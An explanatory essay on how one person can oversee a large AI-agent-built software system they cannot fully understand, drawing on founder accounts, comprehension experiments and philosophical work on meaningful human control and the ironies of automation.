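# Overseeing AI-built systems that one person runs but cannot fully understand

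## How does one person come to run a system too large to understand?

Until recently, organizations wrote nearly all software with several hundred thousand lines of code. Dozens of people worked on it over years, and anyone who wondered why a part behaved oddly could usually find a colleague who had built or repaired it. In 2026, one person can have AI models write software of that size in a few months, then put it on the internet and charge for it. That person, the operator, is responsible to customers for the system, but may have read very little of its code and may not know how to program.

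A few terms recur throughout the subject. A codebase is the full set of files that make up a piece of software. A production system is the software that real customers use, rather than a copy developers experiment on, so an error in it makes somebody lose money, data or time. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and checks the result against the expected one. For example, a test might confirm that a customer who cancels in March isn't billed in April. Large projects have thousands of tests and run them after every change. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the codebase that someone can read before merging them, which means making them part of the software.

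### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI model that plans, writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human help. Suppose an operator types "Let customers pause their subscription for a month." The agent searches the codebase for files that deal with subscriptions, reads them and plans the change. It edits the files, perhaps a dozen, and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and reruns the test. It writes tests for the new feature, then opens a pull request with a summary of what it did. The operator can read every changed line, read only the summary, or let the change merge automatically once the tests pass.

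Commercial products add more automatic checks to this loop. In Indie Hackers' *Building a fully-agentic engineer and growing it to $500k ARR*, the maker of one such agent describes a system that turns an idea into an architecture and a list of tasks. It then carries out each task in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm. Before the change reaches the customer's codebase, software checks the code for common errors and loads the pages in a browser to see whether they look right. The maker says an agent can work on one project without help for hours or days.

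The model behind an agent keeps no memory of its own between sessions, so it starts each one with no information about earlier decisions except what past sessions left in the code or in written notes. Operators therefore keep rules in text files that the agent reads when it starts. Horne (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, describes running a start-up for student athletes this way. He writes each rule once, in plain language, and turns every correction into a new rule.

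The amount of code produced no longer depends on how much people can read and write, because nothing in the loop requires a human to look at it. A programmer working by hand produces only what they can think through and type. In a team, the need to read one another's work also limits output. Agents remove the typing limit, and the reading limit applies only if the operator chooses to read the code. Agents can also work in parallel. Horne keeps one main session for the overall picture and gives research, review and building to others. His post advertises his company, so his claim to have set up most of it in two days may be exaggerated, but less promotional accounts describe much the same way of working.

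The builders also report similar speeds. *177,000 lines of code* (2026) describes a three-month project to build a management platform for an agency, which replaced six or seven paid products. In Electric's *From science fiction to reality you can build difficult things now* (2026), a developer describes building a browser-based design program of about 70,000 lines in two weeks, with agents writing essentially all of it. All these figures come from the builders. Line counts measure size, not quality, and agents can be wordy, but a wordy codebase is no easier to know than a terse one.

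### DrawSolve

James Stryker had designed hardware for more than 23 years, some of it at Apple, but had never worked deeply in software. He had written calculators in MATLAB, a programming environment that engineers use for numerical work. Each took him one to three days and answered a single question. In *5 Months Building With AI*, Stryker (2026) recounts how he resigned in April, started on the code in June and worked more than 100 hours a week for five months. He built DrawSolve, an engineering calculator that starts from a hand sketch and a problem described in plain words. AI models work out which physical situations apply and how the parts interact, and conventional software then computes the answer. By launch, the product had more than 300,000 lines of code, plus tests about three quarters as long. He used over a thousand agent sessions to build it, six or seven a day.

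Five months of 100-hour weeks come to roughly 2,200 hours, so the code grew by nearly 140 lines for every hour Stryker worked. A person can read 140 lines of code in an hour, but doing so every hour would have left no time for anything else. The figure also excludes code that agents wrote and then replaced.

Stryker spent those hours on decisions. He had expected the work to feel like having a team, but it felt more like losing all the routine tasks and keeping a stream of hard choices about how the system should fit together. The agents would propose elaborate designs that he could "barely comprehend" without checking whether the information those designs needed existed. Every day he had to stop an agent from adding complexity to fix a bug and direct it to the cause instead. Without rigid constraints, agents built similar functions in several places, as one might expect when they cannot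 remember their earlier work, and he then had to debug these functions and make them consistent one by one. To address this, he built systems that recorded each decision and enforced it in every later session.

Stryker ran into this trouble constantly in the novel core of the program, which does the engineering, but rarely in what he calls the derivative pieces (the website, login, payments and hosting). He concludes that agents can handle the derivative work. He may well be right, since programmers have solved these problems in public thousands of times. But he is also an expert in the core, so he would notice a wrong temperature in a heat sink but might miss a subtle flaw in a login system. His experience fits both explanations, and the difference matters a great deal to an operator whose whole product is login and payments.

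DrawSolve originally passed each problem through a chain of 89 steps, which he had tuned over the five months to get accurate results from the models of early 2026. In the product's second week on the market, newly released models could handle whole stretches of that chain in a single step. Within weeks of the launch, he had rebuilt it with 15 steps and about 100,000 fewer lines of code, and by his account the product improved. What he had learned about the old chain became much less useful.

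DrawSolve is not a reckless project. Stryker allows no unmonitored loops in the product, according to a summary of the account in Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026). In such a loop, a model's output becomes its next instructions with nobody watching. Engineering teams are already trying DrawSolve, but it is very new, and so far the only account of how it was made comes from its founder.

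### How common such businesses are

Official statistics do not count people in Stryker's position separately. The closest US measure is the number of applications for an employer identification number, the tax number a business needs before it can hire and often before it can get insurance or credit. The Census Bureau also estimates which applicants are likely to hire. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of these data, which found that applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed largely flat. The gap is wider in the information sector, which includes software publishing. Gusto's *The Economy Explained* (2026) reports that total applications in that sector grew 44.6% over the year to June 2026, while those from likely employers grew 4.7%.

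It is harder to establish whether AI is the cause. The economist Liya Palagashvili, interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *AI powered business formation* (2026), compared the sectors where firms use AI most with the rest. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel for years, but between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, solo applications rose 26.8% in the high-AI group and hardly changed in the other. She calls this preliminary evidence and says it cannot establish AI as the primary cause. Remote work had already made independent work easier in many of the same sectors, and Axios notes that tax changes pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses.

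Filing a business application also doesn't mean that someone goes on to build a company. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, reports that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while the share of working Americans who own a business full-time has stayed at about 6.1%. Many of the new filers resemble his hypothetical home health aide, who registers to see private clients at weekends. Most one-person firms do not seem to pay for AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) used the bank payments of 4.6 million small firms and found that by December 2025 only 15.3% of those without employees had ever bought an AI service, compared with 26.1% of those with employees. Among all paying firms, the median bill was about $30 a month, which looks more like a chatbot subscription than a group of agents running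 all day. The data exclude free tools and are a year old.

Few people earn more than $1 million a year from a business they run alone, but their number more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to data from the payments company Stripe cited in The Peak's *Solopreneur businesses are on the rise*. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau used to assume that any business above a certain revenue had employees, and raised those thresholds only in 2022. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) estimates that new firms that do hire are also starting smaller, with about 25% fewer employees in the industries most exposed to generative AI.

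One-person firms are multiplying, and more of them earn a lot of money. No one knows how many of their owners depend on a large system that agents built, but it is probably a small fraction.

### Three kinds of operator

People who run such systems differ in what they could find out if they tried. Some are programmers who could read the code but do not. *Building low-level software with only coding agents* describes how one programmer had agents produce almost 38,000 lines of image-compression software in five days, over half of it tests, and wrote none by hand. A programmer could understand any file in such a project in an afternoon, but does not have enough time to read them all. This lack of time is easy to overlook in a small project. *Agentic Engineering* describes a personal assistant of about 7,300 lines, built through agents by another programmer, which a determined reader could still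 get through in a few days.

Others are experts in a different field who can read little or none of the code. In *Building Browser-based design tools using AI coding assistants*, Neiswender reports making four tools for architects, including a calculator for heating and cooling loads, purely by describing what he wanted. He argues that writing such descriptions is valuable in itself, because an architect who must state exactly what a correct calculation does turns unspoken professional knowledge into something others can test. These operators can judge the system's answers within their own expertise, but they have no comparable way to judge how it stores passwords. Stryker mostly belongs in this group, despite his MATLAB experience.

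The remaining kind is the small team in which each member assumes that another understands the system. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a fictional example in *Bob's Company* (2026). Bob owns a software firm with 16 engineers, discovers coding agents and dismisses all but three of the engineers. At weekends he dictates requests to his agent, and on Monday the three find many pull requests to "review" (the quotation marks are Ronacher's). Bob can assume that the engineers understand the changes because they approved them, while the engineers can assume that Bob does because he asked for them. Ronacher says he doesn't know how many people like Bob exist, but teams this small do produce changes at a high rate. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that three engineers directing agents on a product of about a million lines of code merged an average of 3.5 pull requests each per day.

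### A hypothetical billing service

In an invented example, a woman runs a subscription billing service on her own. Her customers are small businesses, such as gyms, newsletters and a coffee roaster, and the service collects money from their subscribers. It must charge each card the right amount on the right date, retry when a bank declines, adjust the bill when someone changes plan mid-month, add tax, send invoices and pay refunds. Real companies come close to this. *Der Aufstieg von Millionen-Dollar-Unternehmen mit nur einem Mitarbeiter* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz, describes Ben Broca, who has 10,000 paying customers and no employees. AI tools sign up his subscribers, help to write and debug his code, and grant refunds when something goes wrong.

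The billing service has 300,000 lines of code, about as many as DrawSolve had at its launch. Its agents merge 40 changes a day. These are repairs after customer complaints, new tax rates, updates to outside components, requested features and code cleanup. The rate is an assumption about how many changes unattended agents could make for a one-person business, and it is more than ten times the rate per person that OpenAI reported. Forty changes a day amounts to one every twelve minutes of an eight-hour day, and over 14,000 a year.

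The operator knows the subscription trade well. She can follow a short stretch of code with some effort, and she has read a few thousand lines of the 300,000-line system, though some of the lines she read no longer exist. Each morning she checks a screen that shows whether the tests passed, whether the site is up and how much money came in overnight. When a gym owner writes to ask why one member paid $41.30 instead of $40, the operator does not know and has no colleague to ask. She asks an agent, which starts by searching the code.

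## What does the operator stop knowing when an AI writes the code?

Suppose the agent reports that the gym member switched to a more expensive plan just before the billing date, and that the extra $1.30 covers the days in between. That explains the charge, but the gym owner then asks whether the service is supposed to bill for such a short overlap. The agent can find the line that adds the money, but the line doesn't include a reason. The operator can't tell whether she asked for that rule in June or an agent chose it while fixing something else.

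### The theory of a program

Naur (1985) described this kind of missing knowledge in *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the running program solves the problem at hand, and that producing the program is secondary. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, sums up this theory as the knowledge that lets a programmer explain what a program does, modify it and diagnose it when it fails.

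Naur thought a program's text, however carefully written, could not contain its theory. The theory depends on seeing that one situation resembles another, and he held that such resemblances cannot be turned into rules. *Programming as Theory Building*, xrrocha's summary of Naur's essay of the same title, quotes his comparison with resemblances among "human faces, tunes, or tastes of wine". In the billing service, a customer who pauses a subscription for a month might resemble one who has canceled, one with a free month or one who is late to pay. Each choice leads to different invoices and tax. A programmer who has the theory of the billing code can see which existing part should handle the pause, while anyone else can still make the pause work by adding a special case.

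Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team must rebuild its theory. In *Peter Naur*, Mill quotes a related passage in which Naur attributes the decay of a program's text to changes by programmers who lack a proper grasp of the theory.

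Naur wrote about theories that were lost when the people who held them left. Ginac points out that when an agent writes the code, people may never have had a theory of it. He also describes how the theory of someone who does understand a system can gradually go out of date. In an example he invented, an engineer built the part of a payment service that retries failed charges, and three years later she still knows it better than anyone. Over six months she approves AI-written changes to it, and every test passes. Then customers start to see duplicate charges. Relying on her theory, which was correct for the system she built, she goes straight to the check she designed to prevent them. The check recognizes a repeated payment by its label, and it still works. But one of the changes moved the step that creates the label, so each retry now gets a new label and looks like a new payment.

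The billing operator is mostly in the first position, because she never had a theory of most of the code. She may be in the second position for the few thousand lines she once read.

Agents complicate Naur's test of whether a program is alive. The billing service gets forty changes a day, so requests for change are answered, and most of the answers may be good. Arguably, an agent builds enough of the theory in each session, from the code and any notes, to keep the program alive. Naur was writing about people and did not consider this. Even if he would have accepted it, the operator still has to judge whether the agent's answer was intelligent, and she has no theory of her own to judge it by.

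### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Programmers take on technical debt when they write hasty code to save time now, knowing it will be slow and risky to change later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two more kinds of debt. Cognitive debt, which Storey bases on Naur's idea of a theory, builds up in people as a team loses its shared understanding of its system. Intent debt builds up in documents when nobody records the system's goals, constraints and reasons, or keeps those records up to date.

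In the billing service, technical debt might be four copies of the tax calculation. If the operator can't tell which copy applies to refunds, she has cognitive debt. Suppose the service also waits three days before retrying a declined card, because the coffee roaster found that this upset fewer customers. If nobody recorded that reason, the service has intent debt, and an agent cleaning up the code may remove the delay as an oddity. Storey says people should record intent when they make a decision, because they can clean up messy code at any time but may be unable to recover intent later.

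The debts also make one another worse. When the reasons behind a system aren't recorded, people misunderstand it and make poor changes, which make it even harder to understand. Storey thinks AI may well reduce technical debt, since agents can reorganize code and write tests, while making the other two grow faster. If she is right, a codebase could be tidy and well tested without anyone understanding it.

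Storey's main example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. In her first account, one team could no longer make simple changes by week 7 or 8 without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written down their reasons. This is only one team, and its teacher diagnosed the problem afterward. Storey accepts that the code may also have been messy, which alone could make simple changes go wrong. But the students lost track of their design within two months, on a project small enough for a course.

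Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of teams. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also fits a person working alone: the gap between the understanding that is available and the understanding that present or future work requires. On this definition, the debt depends on what the operator has to do. While she only describes features and agents build them well, she needs to know little about the code, and her debt is small. If two agents later give her conflicting explanations of a double charge, she needs to know much more, so her debt grows even though the code hasn't changed.

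### Experiments on programmers

Researchers have begun to measure how much people understand of code that an AI wrote for them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each wrote a short piece of code by hand for one task, produced another with an AI chat for a second, and read only the description of a third. The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades and calculate an invoice.

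Participants did not know they would be tested on their understanding. The experimenter then put small errors, called mutations, into the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. Participants had to find the errors in their own code, in the code they had prompted for, and in a prepared solution to the third task, which they had never seen.

| | Wrote by hand | Produced with AI chat | Never seen |
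|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per error found (adjusted average) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People understood code they had prompted for less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than unfamiliar code. They evidently learned something from prompting, judging the output and fitting it in. On these tasks, programming took about ten minutes less with the chat, and the later search for errors took about thirty seconds more. The losses were larger for participants who pasted the task description into the chat and kept most of the code it returned.

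The billing operator's position is closest to the last column. She has read a description of the feature, often because she wrote it, but has never seen the code. Participants in that position missed a third of the errors, even though they were programmers checking a single short method that they knew contained errors. One in eight of the places they marked had no error.

Memory may explain part of the difference. Participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work, and for 34% in the AI-assisted work. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. The distinction matters for an operator because memory of particular lines fades and agents keep replacing those lines, whereas an understanding of the design might last longer.

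The chat in that experiment only suggested code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits files itself. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a board of 25 squares. Half used the agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code without access to the files.

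The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but knew less about the result. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, they picked the one from their own page 59% of the time, against 96% for the chatbot group. Guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified the purpose of a piece of their code 63% of the time, against 86%. Both groups scored about 75% on questions about how changing a given piece of code would affect the page. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how their product behaves. The second explanation would be good news for an operator, who mostly needs to predict behavior.

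The students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent group started from better code, but its weaker understanding canceled out the advantage. This experiment is also limited because all the participants were students working on one task in one session, and the comparison group had some help from AI too.

Neither experiment shows whether people forget AI-written code faster. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 students who were taking, or had recently finished, their first programming course. They solved three small problems using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming, compared with 69% for the web search group. On a recall quiz immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. After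 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap appeared immediately and did not significantly widen, which suggests that the ChatGPT group had learned less initially. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the web search group.

They had also spent less time on the work, 16 minutes compared with 24, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of thinking less deeply. The distinction doesn't matter to an operator, because she uses agents in order to spend less time on each piece of code.

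Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues summarize an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI generate the code. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people tasks in an existing codebase and found that an AI assistant improved their performance but not their comprehension. Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. However, participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the work or apply it elsewhere. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, which found no significant effect of AI on what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

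Studies with 15 or 21 people could easily miss a modest effect. In Oertel's experiment, with 35 people, the difference between handwritten and AI-assisted code only just reached statistical significance. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that people learn less about code when an AI writes it, though how much less varies a lot with how they use the AI.

### From one method to a whole system

None of these experiments measured how much of a large system a person understands after agents have worked on it for months. In the studies by Oertel, Balepur and Bergh, the largest program was the tic-tac-toe page, whose main file averaged 125 lines in the agent group. The billing service is about 2,400 times as long. The longest delay before a test in those three studies was 48 hours, and no agent changed the code in the meantime.

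The loss is probably greater in a large system. An operator with 40 changes a day gives each one far less attention than these participants gave to a single method. Three of Oertel's participants noticed little or no difference on such small tasks but expected the difference to grow with size. This is extrapolation, though, and people may also understand large systems differently, through their main parts and how those parts connect, which a test on single lines would not detect.

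The AI models in the experiments were also much weaker than those available in late 2026, and stronger models could either reduce or improve people's understanding of the code. When Oertel and colleagues tested the grade calculator task beforehand, their model failed on the first attempt all ten times, so participants who got this task with the chat had to find and repair its mistakes. Five participants said that the errors they had made while programming later helped them find the mutations. People using a model that gets everything right the first time would not have such errors to learn from. However, Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model may write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to follow.

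Ginac proposes a test that would come closer to an operator's situation. The same maintainer would diagnose faults without AI, first in code she had worked out herself and then in code that had changed without her. Ginac has not run the test, and it would not cover an operator who never worked out any of the code.

### Whether people notice

An operator who knows which parts she doesn't understand can at least be careful with them. In Oertel's experiment, 18 of the 33 participants who gave ratings reported no difference between their understanding of the handwritten and the AI-assisted code, although on average there was one. Twelve rated their understanding of the handwritten code higher, and three rated it lower. The ratings were informative, because people who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per error. In Balepur's study, too,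 students who felt they understood their code generally did.

People who notice the gap don't seem to change their behavior much. Screen recordings from Oertel's experiment show no obvious difference in how people checked the two kinds of code, although they had saved ten minutes they could have spent checking. Ten participants admitted they had looked at the generated code only superficially. One described the method as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for later. Balepur's students preferred the agent even though they recognized that they understood less with it.

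These participants were also judging one small piece of code they had just submitted, at a researcher's request. In ordinary work, nobody asks an operator how well she understands the refund code, and she may not have thought about it for months. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident, even when the AI was wrong. Ginac's engineer would presumably have rated her understanding of the payment code highly.

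Practitioners' accounts are consistent with this. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them blog posts and articles by working programmers. The writers describe a gap in their understanding that stays hidden because the code runs, the tests pass and the features ship. They notice it when they have to change something or deal with an outage. Storey reports that several practitioners, including the programmer Simon Willison, describe getting lost in their own projects and finding it harder to add features with confidence.

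The review also suggests that the problem may reinforce itself. People who accept AI output without thinking it through lose their understanding of the system. They are then less able to judge the next proposal and have little choice but to accept it too. According to the review, this loop still needs to be investigated. The review's sources can't show how common any of this is, because people who write about a problem are not a representative sample. The sources are also not fully independent, since many responded to Storey's February 2026 blog post and she co-wrote the review, although it excluded posts that merely restated her position.

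### Handing maintenance back to the AI

Some people know they don't understand the code and carry on anyway. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people at 12 organizations who build coding agents and mostly use such agents in their own work. Several described changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines that nobody could read, and teams that put off understanding them as long as the code worked. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," and felt there was no choice but to keep going.

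This seems to contradict the practitioners who say the gap stays hidden, but both can be true. A person can know she doesn't understand parts of the system without knowing which of them will cause trouble.

When something broke, some of these teams asked an agent to analyze and fix the bug, then ran the existing tests to see whether anything else had stopped working. Lyu and colleagues asked 80 other builders of such agents to rate this practice, and 53.9% considered it effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. The researchers say it bypasses the debt and increases dependence on the AI. A more popular idea, at 67.1%, was to keep the specifications, tests and tools needed to regenerate the software, and to treat the code itself as disposable. Ginac objects that regenerating code makes matters worse, because it produces a new program without anyone forming a theory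 of it.

His objection is strong if people will eventually need the theory. If agents can always repair the system, or rebuild it from a good specification, the operator could manage without understanding the code, as most people do with their cars. Lyu's figures are weak evidence either way, because they are opinions from a year when the models changed quickly, and because most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, where a colleague can step in if the agent fails. The billing operator has nobody else to give a bug to, so she normally returns it to the agent.

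### Explaining code before accepting it

An obvious remedy is to make people explain each change before they accept it. Tavantzis and colleagues found several versions of this proposal, which they call comprehension gates. In one, the agent quizzes the programmer about the new code and blocks the change until the answers are satisfactory. Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand every AI-written change before it reaches customers.

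None of the experiments above tested such a rule. The closest evidence is about habits that people chose for themselves. Qiao's participants understood more when they frequently checked the AI's output. Among Balepur's students, the seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But those seven also knew more about programming beforehand, and the groups are tiny. Even they averaged less than the chatbot group, who had written their own code.

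Asking the agent for an explanation did not seem to help. The six students who asked averaged 64%, about the same as those who pasted the requirements into the prompt, though the students who asked may have been the most confused to begin with. Storey warns that an AI's explanations can make a team appear to understand and make the real gap harder to see. Requiring people to explain the code in their own words might avoid this, since they could not meet that requirement just by reading.

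If the billing operator needed five minutes to explain each of the day's 40 changes, the rule would take her three hours and twenty minutes. She can barely read the code, so she would base most of her explanations on the agent's summaries. Only another agent would be available to check them. She could limit the rule to the riskiest code, but one practitioner in Tavantzis's review says logins, payments, data deletion and database changes most need a human who takes responsibility for them, and those areas make up most of a billing service.

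## What would meaningful oversight require of someone who cannot know the whole system?

The billing operator can't explain every change her agents make, but overseeing the service may not require that. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to define what a person needs to oversee an automated system, mostly with other cases in mind, such as a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis or an officer responsible for an autonomous weapon. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the usual models of oversight assume a classifier, a program that sorts cases and gives each result to a human. The billing service gives its operator very few results to judge. It charges cards while she sleeps, and agents keep changing the billing code.

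### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not give. The billing operator has a great deal of this power over the system as a whole, because she controls the hosting and payment processor accounts and can switch everything off. She has less power over a single fault. If an agent proposes only one repair for a double charge, she can approve or refuse it, but refusing leaves customers paying twice.

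In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with a support system that offered six, four, two or only one possible action. People offered a single action chose faster and more accurately, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, an operator who only approves the agent's one proposal may come to see the outcome as the agent's doing.

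Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. This is the operator's weakest point, because she can switch the service off but may not know when she should. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. The operator's morning screen shows how much money came in overnight. If a fault charges some customers twice, that number goes up, and she may mistake the error for higher sales.

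Self-control, in this account, means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through. She may lack it if she is severely short of sleep, or if her task is so dull that her mind wanders. The operator works alone, is often tired, and has nobody to take over at the end of a shift. Even short periods of checking can be discouraging. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

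An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues warn about conflicts between roles, as when a hiring manager must both pick the best candidates and watch for unfairness. The billing operator is owner, developer and overseer at once. Looking for faults takes her time away from the business, and she keeps the money from any overcharge that nobody finds. These incentives could lead even an honest operator to keep putting off the search. But she loses the business if customers stop trusting it, which gives her a stronger reason to care than many employees have.

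### Responsibility without understanding

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible. Taken alone, this oddly implies that the less the operator knows about her system, the less she is to blame for what it does.

An older account of control avoids this result. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) write mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

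Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, both in circumstances that have occurred and in those that haven't yet. An image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies shows how this can fail. It was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

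The operator wants nobody to pay after canceling, however they cancel. Suppose the code stops charging people when they click a cancel button, and so far everyone has canceled that way, so last month's records show no wrong charges. If a gym member then cancels at the front desk and the gym reports it by email, the charges will continue because nobody clicked the button.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how its use may affect the world. She must also be in a position to understand that other people may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army might fail this test. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

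The billing operator accepts that she is responsible, but neither she nor anyone else understands much of what her system can do. The commanders could at least have called the programmers, but she has no equivalent people to ask. The company that trained the AI model has never heard of her service, and the AI agent that wrote the refund code has no memory of writing it.

One might reply that she is "in a position to" understand because she could hire someone to study the code, though this is more plausible for an operator who can program and could read any file she chose. A better reply is that tracing concerns the system's capabilities and effects, which a person can know a lot about without reading code. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of what he believes about his aircraft. He must still check beforehand that the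 aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and later finds himself unable to avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission.

A drunk driver can't control her car at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Similarly, an operator who sells a service without finding out how it might harm people can be responsible for a harm she couldn't have prevented when it happened. Holding her responsible doesn't give her more control, though. It also doesn't determine how a court would rule, since meaningful human control remains a vague and contested idea in law, as Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

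### Losing the practice needed for emergencies

An operator who meets these conditions at launch may not keep meeting them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people learn to handle unusual situations only through practice and feedback. After months of watching, the operator has lost some of the skill needed for routine work, and an emergency requires even more.

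Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her time depended on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. The billing operator resembles those later operators because she has never run the service's code by hand or repaired it. The experiments on programmers suggest that she learns little about code by having agents write it.

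Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Making people write down readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls even this "an impossible task" if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

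Bainbridge's argument does not transfer completely. Some of the plants she discussed could fail within seconds, whereas an operator often has hours or days to think about a billing error, and Bainbridge notes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Automatic controllers in 1983 also couldn't diagnose and repair themselves, as agents often can. The operator may never have to fix the payment code, but she does have to judge whether the agent's diagnosis is right, and that skill also needs practice. As agents improve, she will see fewer failures to practice on. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training for this reason. She suggested regular periods of manual control, or rehearsals on a simulator. A billing operator could rehearse on a copy of her service that charges no real cards.

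### The case against requiring oversight

If people are this bad at overseeing machines, requiring them to do it may be worse than having no rule. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then help legitimize flawed algorithms, because a human is officially in charge, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

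*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Policies that keep a human in the loop remain popular anyway, and Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that they are quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

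The billing operator could truthfully write on her website that a human oversees every payment run. A gym owner would find this reassuring, even though the operator might not recognize a wrong charge. This is Green's objection on a small scale, and I think it holds in full. His worry about accountability applies less well here. A clerk who has to approve an agency's algorithm can become a scapegoat for a decision made above him, but the operator chose to run her system this way and keeps the profits.

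Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed. Because people have caught automated systems' errors in some studies, they think it premature to dismiss oversight before defining what would make it effective. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can have several layers. One person might correct individual outputs, another might look for patterns over weeks, and a third might enforce legal duties, though one person can fill more than one of these roles. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two. A sole operator avoids that problem but has no second person to catch what she misses.

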